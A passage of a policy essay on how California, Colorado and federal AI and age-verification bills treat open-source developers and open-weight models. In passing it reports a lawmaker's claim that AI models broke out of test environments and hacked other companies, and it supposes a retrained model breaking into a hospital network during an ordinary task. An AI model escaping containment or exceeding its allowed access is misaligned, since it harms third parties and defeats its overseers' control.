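Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that approach, and Newsom signed it that September. *Why California's new AI safety law succeeded where SB 1047 failed* (Loconsolo, 2025) says the law makes large AI companies disclose their safety protocols and keep to them. The law does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue of more than $500 million.

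SB 53 does not exempt open-weight developers. The law counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deployment, so Meta would have to publish a safety report before posting the weights of a new model above the threshold. Howard would separate release from deployment, but treating them the same does little harm here because an open developer can write a report before release. The developer must also report serious incidents it discovers, though it will probably discover fewer than a company that can monitor its users.

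SB 53 is therefore much easier for open developers to accept than the first draft of SB 1047. Open developers were not solely responsible for the change, because closed companies had also opposed the earlier bill and Wiener had his own reasons to write something the governor would sign. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025), he discussed the lessons he had taken from the fight over SB 1047.

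### An age law written for Apple and Microsoft

While California was settling its AI safety law, it passed a technology law about children with the same kind of mistake. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 1043, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then tell apps which of four age brackets the user falls into. Apps must treat that signal as the main evidence of the user's age. These requirements start in January 2027.

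This suits Apple, which makes the iPhone's operating system, runs its app store and manages its customers' accounts, but not Linux, which many groups package in their own versions, such as Debian and Fedora. Volunteers maintain some of these versions. A user can download one, install it and create a username that exists only on that computer, without any company knowing the account exists. A volunteer could add a question about age, but anyone with the code could delete it.

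AB 1043 applied to any person who "develops, licenses, or controls" an operating system. It defined an app's developer as anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" it, which could include a volunteer who maintains one component. The maximum fine is $2,500 per affected child for negligence and $7,500 for an intentional violation. A project could owe $1 million for negligence that affected 400 children.

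Google, OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Pinterest backed the law, and the Assembly passed it 58 to 0, according to Engadget's *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*. Meta's support for open AI models evidently didn't lead it to oppose a bill that threatened volunteer operating systems. Perhaps nobody there thought about Linux, or perhaps Meta cared more about shifting age checks to someone else.

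### How Colorado added its exemption

In early 2026, Colorado legislators were considering a similar bill, SB 26-051. It's FOSS's *A Linux Hardware Maker is Convincing Colorado to Leave Open Source Alone* reports that, as of February, the bill had no exception for open source. System76, a Denver company that sells Linux computers, published its objections on March 5. Four days later its founder, Carl Richell, met Senator Matt Ball, one of the bill's authors.

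That evening, Soller (2026) relayed Richell's account to other Linux developers in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API*, writing that Ball himself had suggested excluding open-source software. Richell kept working with Ball on the wording, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on June 3, according to Colorado House Democrats' *ICYMI* (2026).

Richell's case is the best evidence so far that an open-source developer changed a law. The bill had no exemption when he met its author, who then proposed one, and the final text includes it. Richell has a stake in the matter, but his account matches the public versions of the bill. He also runs a business, so his success doesn't show that an unpaid maintainer would have got the same meeting.

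The final law covers more than operating systems. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-051* excludes code repositories, where developers share their work, and containers, which package software so it runs the same way on different machines. GitHub's *Why age assurance laws matter for developers* had raised the question of whether such laws could apply to code hosting. Thinking to exclude containers requires familiarity with how developers distribute software.

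### How California fixed its law

California's correction began with complaints from streaming services and video game developers, whose customers often share accounts across a family's devices. Newsom asked legislators to address those complaints when he signed AB 1043, and Wicks introduced AB 1856 in response in February 2026.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 1856* (2026), lists the groups that had taken a position on the bill by April 21. Two children's and community groups supported it, and the Motion Picture Association and two technology trade groups opposed it or wanted changes. The analysis lists no open-source organisation and doesn't mention Linux or open source. Its writer, Josh Tosney, had also worked on the SB 1047 analysis, so the committee had someone who knew about a similar problem. The bill already limited the duty to operating systems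 with an account setup feature, which would have helped some volunteer projects.

Legislators added the open-source exemption within weeks, apparently in the amendments that FastDemocracy's *AB 1856* (2026) dates to May 18. The Assembly passed the amended bill 68 to 1 in late May. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had written to legislators opposing the bill, partly because of the burden on open-source developers. EFF credited the exemption to its own objections and those of the wider open-source community.

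Four organisations, including the Open Source Initiative and the FreeBSD Foundation, published a joint statement on May 27 (Steen-James, 2026, *Open Source Organizations Weigh in on Age Attestation*). If the exemption dates from May 18, their statement may have helped to protect it but can't have produced it. EFF and System76 are more likely to have done so, because both had reached legislators earlier. The statement did give the legislature the view of organisations that maintain the software, which neither a digital rights group nor a computer seller could provide.

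AB 1856 became law on September 10. The final text's definition of an operating system provider no longer includes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under terms that let people copy, redistribute and modify it (reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The definition of an app excludes components not offered to consumers as stand-alone programs, so a volunteer who maintains one piece of a larger program is no longer at risk.

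### An exemption that may be too wide and too narrow

California's wording is flawed because it exempts the distributor rather than the product. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that Microsoft or Google could try to use the exemption, since a company qualifies by distributing any application on open-source terms. Microsoft publishes many open-source applications and could argue that this exempts it as the provider of Windows. No court or attorney general has ruled on the question, and a judge might well reject a reading that would leave the law with little effect.

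The exemption may also fail to cover people it was meant for. EFF noted that it is part of the definition of an operating system provider, so it is unclear whether open-source applications are exempt. EFF also couldn't tell how the exemption applies when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product.

Colorado's exemption is better in one respect, because it applies only if the distributor places no restrictions on installing modified versions. A phone maker that publishes its code but locks its phones would still be subject to the bill. But Colorado too exempts anyone who distributes "an operating system or application", so Microsoft could still make its argument.

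The same wording would cause more trouble in an AI bill. If a legislature exempted any company that "distributes a model" under an open licence, OpenAI could use its one open release to claim the exemption for ChatGPT. The drafter would need to exempt the particular model rather than the company, and probably only from the duties that its developer can't perform once others have copies.

### Slater's argument about capacity

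In *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026), technology policy writer Derek Slater draws a hopeful conclusion from California's recent debates. He agrees with critics that many bills assume one company controls its product throughout. Open-source developers noticed where this assumption was wrong and got legislators to fix the bills without giving up their aims. But this took people with technical and legal expertise, and Slater thinks there are too few of them for the number of bills to come.

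Slater has good evidence for his first point. Legislators readily accepted corrections once they understood the problem, and Ball offered one at his first meeting with Richell. Slater also says that duties should depend on what a person knows and controls, rather than on a general exemption for openness. The age laws don't quite follow that principle, because they exempt software based on its licence. A company could sell Linux laptops, manage its customers' accounts and still be exempt, although it could easily ask customers their ages. California's earlier condition about account setup was closer to the principle.

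Open-source developers have few people working on state AI bills. Katie Steen-James is the Open Source Initiative's first full-time US policy manager, and she tracks both federal and state proposals, according to All Things Open's *How to engage with policy makers when you’re a developer*. She warns that state AI bills often fail to separate those who develop a model from those who deploy it. She would have to read more than five bills a day to get through all 1,346 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by June 2026 in one working year, not counting time spent contacting legislators. The Initiative also runs a coalition for nonprofits that have no policy staff, which spreads the work but adds few people to do it.

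The Colorado case suggests that developers can sometimes get a bill corrected without a large organisation. Richell needed a clear objection, time to pursue it and a senator willing to meet him. It may be rarer for a developer to notice a bill in time. Slater's examples can't show how often bills go unnoticed, because he chose cases in which somebody noticed. If a bill in another state led a small project to block users there, nobody might ever write about it.

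### Late corrections

The process worked reasonably well on these two bills, partly because the corrections came early. Wiener's first shutdown clause lasted about four months, and no developer ever had to obey it. Colorado added its exemption before its bill became law. Public drafts are supposed to attract objections, and a sponsor can't consult everyone before writing the first one, though the people who objected had to drop their own work to do so.

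AB 1043 is harder to defend. The legislature passed it with no votes against it in the Assembly. One Linux maintainer reading the draft in 2025 could have pointed out that some operating systems have no company behind them, but the faulty definitions stayed in the law for eleven months. California corrected them less than four months before they would have taken effect. By then, developers on Ubuntu's mailing list were already discussing how to build the age interface.

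The streaming and game companies had contacted Newsom before he signed the law, and he asked for a new bill on their behalf. Open-source developers got their exemption through an amendment to that bill. If the streaming companies had been satisfied with the law in 2025, the developers would have had to find a legislator willing to introduce another bill.

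## How federal bills have treated open-weight models

In Colorado and California, dated drafts show roughly when legislators added an exemption for open source. Congress has left a less complete record, because most of its major AI texts are frameworks, discussion drafts or bills that never reached a vote. These texts still show a large change in attitude toward open-weight models. In 2023 two senators treated the leak of an American model as a danger to the public. By late 2026 the chairmen of two House committees were complaining that America had no open model good and cheap enough to compete with China's.

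### The leaked Llama model and the 2023 framework

Meta announced its first Llama model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within days someone posted them online for anyone to download. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risks. They said the company had included few protections and should have expected the model to spread.

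The senators wrote that when a user asked for a note pretending to be someone's son and begging for money, ChatGPT refused and Llama complied. This was a fair comparison of the two products, but only OpenAI could fix its model for every user.

The letter had no legal force. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 and let most businesses use it for free.

In September 2023 the two senators published a one-page framework for an AI law. Companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence they would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework didn't mention open models.

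Meta could have met most of those conditions before posting any weights. It would have had more trouble with the export controls the senators also wanted, which would limit the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Posting weights publicly could breach those controls.

The best record of who advised the senators is the witness list of the Judiciary subcommittee they led. Six people testified at its hearings that May and July, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and none of them worked mainly on open models. Blumenthal's office also had the fellow who had come from OpenAI. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, later told the subcommittee that many AI models were already open and easy to copy, but the senators had published their framework four days earlier. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified the same day in support of the framework.

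The framework never became law. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, S. 2938, relied on a federal testing programme instead. The programme's staff would also have to propose ways to oversee superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. Nationalisation would work better on a closed developer, since a government that took over an open-weight developer couldn't recover the copies of its model that others had already downloaded. In September 2026 the pair were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

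### The Great American AI Act

The public record shows who negotiated the Great American AI Act more clearly than who advised on it. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Some of the text came from older bills. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces one part to a long-standing proposal to write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Whoever advised on that proposal therefore indirectly influenced the Act.

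Obernolte and Trahan published the draft on June 4, 2026, before introducing a bill, and asked for comments. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte said he wanted to hear from "stakeholders, experts, and the public", and Trahan mentioned workers and researchers, but neither named an adviser or described any provision for open models.

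Their invitation let open-source developers comment early, but it was the kind of broad request that Beth Noveck criticises. A volunteer would have had to search 269 pages to find the few definitions that mattered. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office lists "material modification" as one of the defined terms. A definition like that can decide whether a startup that retrains a downloaded model takes on a developer's duties, as the retraining thresholds did in SB 1047.

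The draft also defined a "large frontier developer" and an "independent verification organization", a private body that would check developers' safety work. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill that followed, says the draft used revenue to decide which developers had to comply. The essay's author had complained that a lab with plenty of capital but no revenue could train the most advanced models without having to comply. That gap would have helped a well-funded lab that gave its models away, whether or not the drafters intended it.

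Few of the published objections were about openness. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, noted that many observers expected the draft to fail because some companies and House Democratic leaders opposed it.

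Overriding state laws would have affected open developers too. DLA Piper thought the draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers, which build the most advanced models. That might have left the Open Source Initiative's only policy manager with fewer state laws to read. But Rep. Erin Houchin, who supported the draft, said states would still be able to protect children, so a state could probably still have passed an age law with the same mistake about Linux as California's.

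### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

By late July the draft had become the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, as Restrepo explained in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026). It set three levels of duties, which *Congress moves at tech pace* describes:

| Level | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports and report incidents |
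| Large | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Also register, publish a safety framework and have an independent audit each year |
| Very large | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending | Also pay a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

The first level closed the gap criticized in the essay, because a lab now had some duties even if it earned nothing. Obernolte and Trahan had asked for comments, and the text then improved on a point that a member of the public had raised. From outside, this is how a useful consultation should look, though they may have noticed the problem themselves or heard about it from someone else.

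EleutherAI would still have no duties. Its largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^22 operations, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. Meta would probably reach the top level if it trained a model above the threshold. The essay predicted that only about five companies would train one.

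These levels depend on size and spending, so they apply equally to open and closed developers. Equal treatment works for a safety framework or a test before release, but less well for continuous assessment, which can't cover copies of a model running on other people's machines.

Trahan later revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version, though he and Trahan are still talking. The revised bill has no binding federal safety standards, but it would give the government power to block dangerous models. It also leaves stronger state laws in place, so open-source developers would still have to follow them.

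Anthropic's leaked draft bill would override some of those laws. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### A bill to promote American open models

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act is the most favourable of these texts to open weights. The bill, which advanced in Congress in September 2026, is meant to promote American open models.

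Anyone drafting a bill to promote American models and warn buyers about Chinese ones has to decide which models are American. If a startup in Ohio downloads Qwen, retrains it and posts the result, an American company has made the final version, but a Chinese company did most of the training. Retraining can remove some of the political content that worries legislators, as it did with Dolphin, but it may leave other problems that nobody has found. Warning buyers against every model built on a Chinese one would harm American startups and university labs that had not hidden where their models came from.

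The definition of "open" would matter just as much, because it would decide whether the programme supported Meta's models or only those like Ai2's.

### The House investigation of Chinese models

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party began investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees published their findings that November.

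The chairmen named some of those they had consulted, which is unusual for these texts. Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, supplied documents and briefings. The House Homeland Security Committee said investigators also consulted frontier developers and cybersecurity executives, received classified briefings and held private roundtables with agencies, industry and academics.

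The three named companies represent one open-source interest, the businesses that use open models. They could explain why an American company would choose a Chinese model, and one of the committees' findings gives such reasons: cost, customisation and performance. The chairmen named no community developer in their account of the investigation. EleutherAI or Ai2 could have told them what a nonprofit would need to build an American alternative.

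That alternative comes first among the recommendations but gets only about one page. The chairmen gave about five pages to sharing information on threats and strengthening defences, and three to finding out which models American companies are running. Page counts are a crude measure, but they suggest the committees had more detailed ideas about managing Chinese models than about replacing them.

They also recommended penalties for "illicit extraction", their term for distillation by Chinese companies that use proxy networks and fake accounts to collect American models' outputs.

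The chairmen identified a risk that open-source supporters seldom mention: a company can keep running the copy of a model it has, but it may not get the next version on the same terms. Under new licences from some Chinese developers, large commercial users must negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

Supporters of open weights have mostly answered such concerns by asking for better American models. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers who meet certain conditions. This would help a nonprofit that fears a lawsuit, if it could afford to meet them.

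### Would the SAFE AI Act license publication?

Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026. They released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not name any advisers when they announced their outline for AI safety legislation. Beyer said they were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those experts could include open-source developers, but safety was the only speciality he mentioned.

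Jacobs justified the bill by pointing out that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, as OpenAI's had done to Hugging Face. This is a good argument for regulating what happens inside labs, but it has little bearing on whether people should be able to post weights.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Critics say the draft would require a licence to publish a model, which is a broader claim than this account supports.

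The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced at about the same time, would create a true licensing regime, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer whose model met the standards could apparently release it unless the secretary objected. The two systems may feel similar to a company with government evaluators in its offices, but if officials were slow to decide, the company could release a model that met the standards under the SAFE AI Act, while it would have to wait under Schiff's bill.

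A power to block releases could still restrict open models much more than hosted ones, even if the bill never mentioned open models. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is dangerous. The official can let a developer host the model and order a shutdown if something goes wrong, but can't reverse the release once a developer has posted the weights. A cautious official would reasonably demand stronger evidence of safety from the open developer, and might never get enough.

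Better wording can't entirely remove this problem, because it follows from the nature of open weights. Congress could limit it by requiring officials to compare an open model with what people can already download, and to publish their reasons for blocking the model.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency orders raise the shutdown problem again, because the commerce secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model almost as soon as the bill became law. The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the problem by limiting its shutdown duty to companies that operate a model. Neither Jacobs's announcement nor Hashim and colleagues' summary explains whether the SAFE AI Act does the same, so an open-source developer would first need to check how the bill defines the companies it covers.

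Howard would probably approve of the draft bill's requirement for tests before both internal and external deployment, since he sees no safety reason to treat the two differently. But Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer also chose to cover release, and Howard points out that such rules place little burden on companies like OpenAI and Anthropic because their business is deployment.

### Who would pay for a modified model's mistakes?

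The second criticism is that the draft would make developers liable for versions of their models that other people modified. Hashim and colleagues write that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

Suppose Meta posts the weights of a new model, and a startup retrains it to manage computer networks. The startup's version breaks into a hospital's system while trying to finish an ordinary task. The hospital can show that nobody intended the break-in, but it also has to show whose model did it. The model could count as Meta's, because Meta did most of the training, or as the startup's, because the startup changed its behavior and gave it access to a network.

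The summary doesn't answer that question, so it doesn't show that the critics are right. But if the bill has no rule for modified models, their fear is reasonable, because lawyers for the hospital would prefer to sue Meta, which has more money. SB 1047's author eventually set a threshold of $10 million of retraining, and a federal drafter could use a similar threshold or ask which change caused the harm.

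The word "unintended" seems to narrow the liability. If a criminal downloads a model and tells it to attack the hospital, the criminal intended the attack. On that reading, open developers would be liable for accidents but not for deliberate misuse, the harm that opponents of open weights usually emphasise. A court might still ask whether "unintended" refers to the developer's intentions or the user's.

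The draft's limits on the pace of development would affect open and closed labs more evenly. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gain capabilities, or the computing power and other inputs that go into them. A lab could comply during training whether or not it planned to release the weights. But outsiders could keep improving a model after its release, and most of them would be too small for the regulator to notice.

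Safety advocates had asked for several of the SAFE AI Act's main provisions two months earlier. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and FAR.AI asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. The bill has versions of all three. The groups didn't ask for special restrictions on open weights, so the difficulties the bill creates for open developers may be a side effect.

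Hashim called the bill the strongest of the three frontier proposals, but objected that most of it wouldn't take effect for 18 months. A closed model released during that time would come under the new rules when they started, while copies of an open one would remain in circulation.

Open-source groups have had only a few days to respond to the draft. They will probably make a complaint like the one Masnick (2026) made about Anthropic in July. Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick argued that the company wanted to ban everything that made them good. Open-weight models could face a similar problem under the draft if the government allowed open release in principle but set standards that no modifiable model could meet.

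### A duty of care in the Senate

Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, is working on an AI bill with Mark Warner and Andy Kim. He argues that Congress should set safety rules before something "horrifying" happens (Grube, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*, 2026).

One approach senators discussed in September was a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Reuters didn't connect the talks to Schatz's bill, so the bill may not contain this duty.

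A duty of care could suit open developers better than a fixed list of tasks, because what is reasonable depends on what a developer can control. Nobody could reasonably expect EleutherAI, for example, to monitor other people's computers. But the secretary could decide that a reasonable developer wouldn't post the weights of a very capable model. Open-source developers would therefore want the bill, or at least the official guidance, to list steps that count as reasonable before a release.

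Reuters' sources were a Senate aide and a lobbyist. The lobbyist knew about the proposal while senators were still debating it, when a conversation is enough to change a definition. A volunteer open-source developer would probably have learned of it from the news.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some of these restrictions may result from bad drafting, but others respond to real danger. The House chairmen described a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. An American developer judged it comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

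The chairmen also pointed to South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A company hosting a closed model might have noticed the attacks and shut down the attacker's account.

American restrictions can't do much about these two cases. Zhipu published its model despite already being on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may sell to it. If the United States banned the model, criminals could still use it, but a careful bank would not use it for defence.

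A restriction on American releases makes more sense when an American lab is ahead. If a lab had posted Mythos Preview's weights in the spring, attackers would have had them about five months before a comparable Chinese model appeared. Delaying attackers' access by five months would have been valuable because software companies could use that time to find and fix many of the flaws that such a model exploits.

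By the same reasoning, a restriction should last only until people can download an equally dangerous model from China. After that, blocking the American model protects almost nobody and denies researchers a model whose developer they can question. Congress could restrict only models that are well ahead of the best available open weights, and review each restriction every few months. This probably wouldn't satisfy Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz, but it wouldn't affect EleutherAI.

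### Comparing the texts

The table includes the AI Kill Switch Act for comparison. "Unclear" means that the announcements and accounts discussed above don't settle the question.

| Text | Treatment of open weights | Open-source adviser on record |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Not mentioned, but the licence and export controls could restrict them | None among the six earlier hearing witnesses |
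| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Not mentioned in the sponsors' announcement | None named, though anyone could comment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same size thresholds as closed models | Unclear |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Exempted if the developer only posts weights | None named |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, September 2026 | American models promoted | Unclear |
| House report on Chinese models, November 2026 | American models promoted, Chinese ones treated as a risk | Three businesses named, no community developer |
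| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Restricted by the need for approval before release | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Restricted if the commerce secretary blocks a release | None named |
| Schatz–Warner–Kim bill | Unclear | Unclear |

The texts that promote open weights may reflect lobbying, since they appeared after the companies' open letter of July 2026, but they also appeared after Chinese models had become popular with American businesses. That trend could have led even a legislator who had never met an open-source developer to support American alternatives. Congress also had reasons other than the letter to consider the idea respectable, since the House task force had found little reason to restrict open models in 2024 and the White House exempted them from its testing framework in August 2026.

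Community developers' influence would be easier to see in a provision that rivalry with China doesn't explain. A legislator who mainly wants to beat China has no obvious reason to require published training data, use the Open Source Initiative's definition or exempt unpaid maintainers from paperwork, but EleutherAI and the Initiative have clear reasons to want such provisions. If one appeared in a later version of the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a researcher could try to find out who had asked for it.

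Rivalry with China also gives open-source developers unreliable support. Legislators who want American open models because Chinese ones are popular may lose interest if those become less popular, or if Chinese companies start using American weights to catch up.
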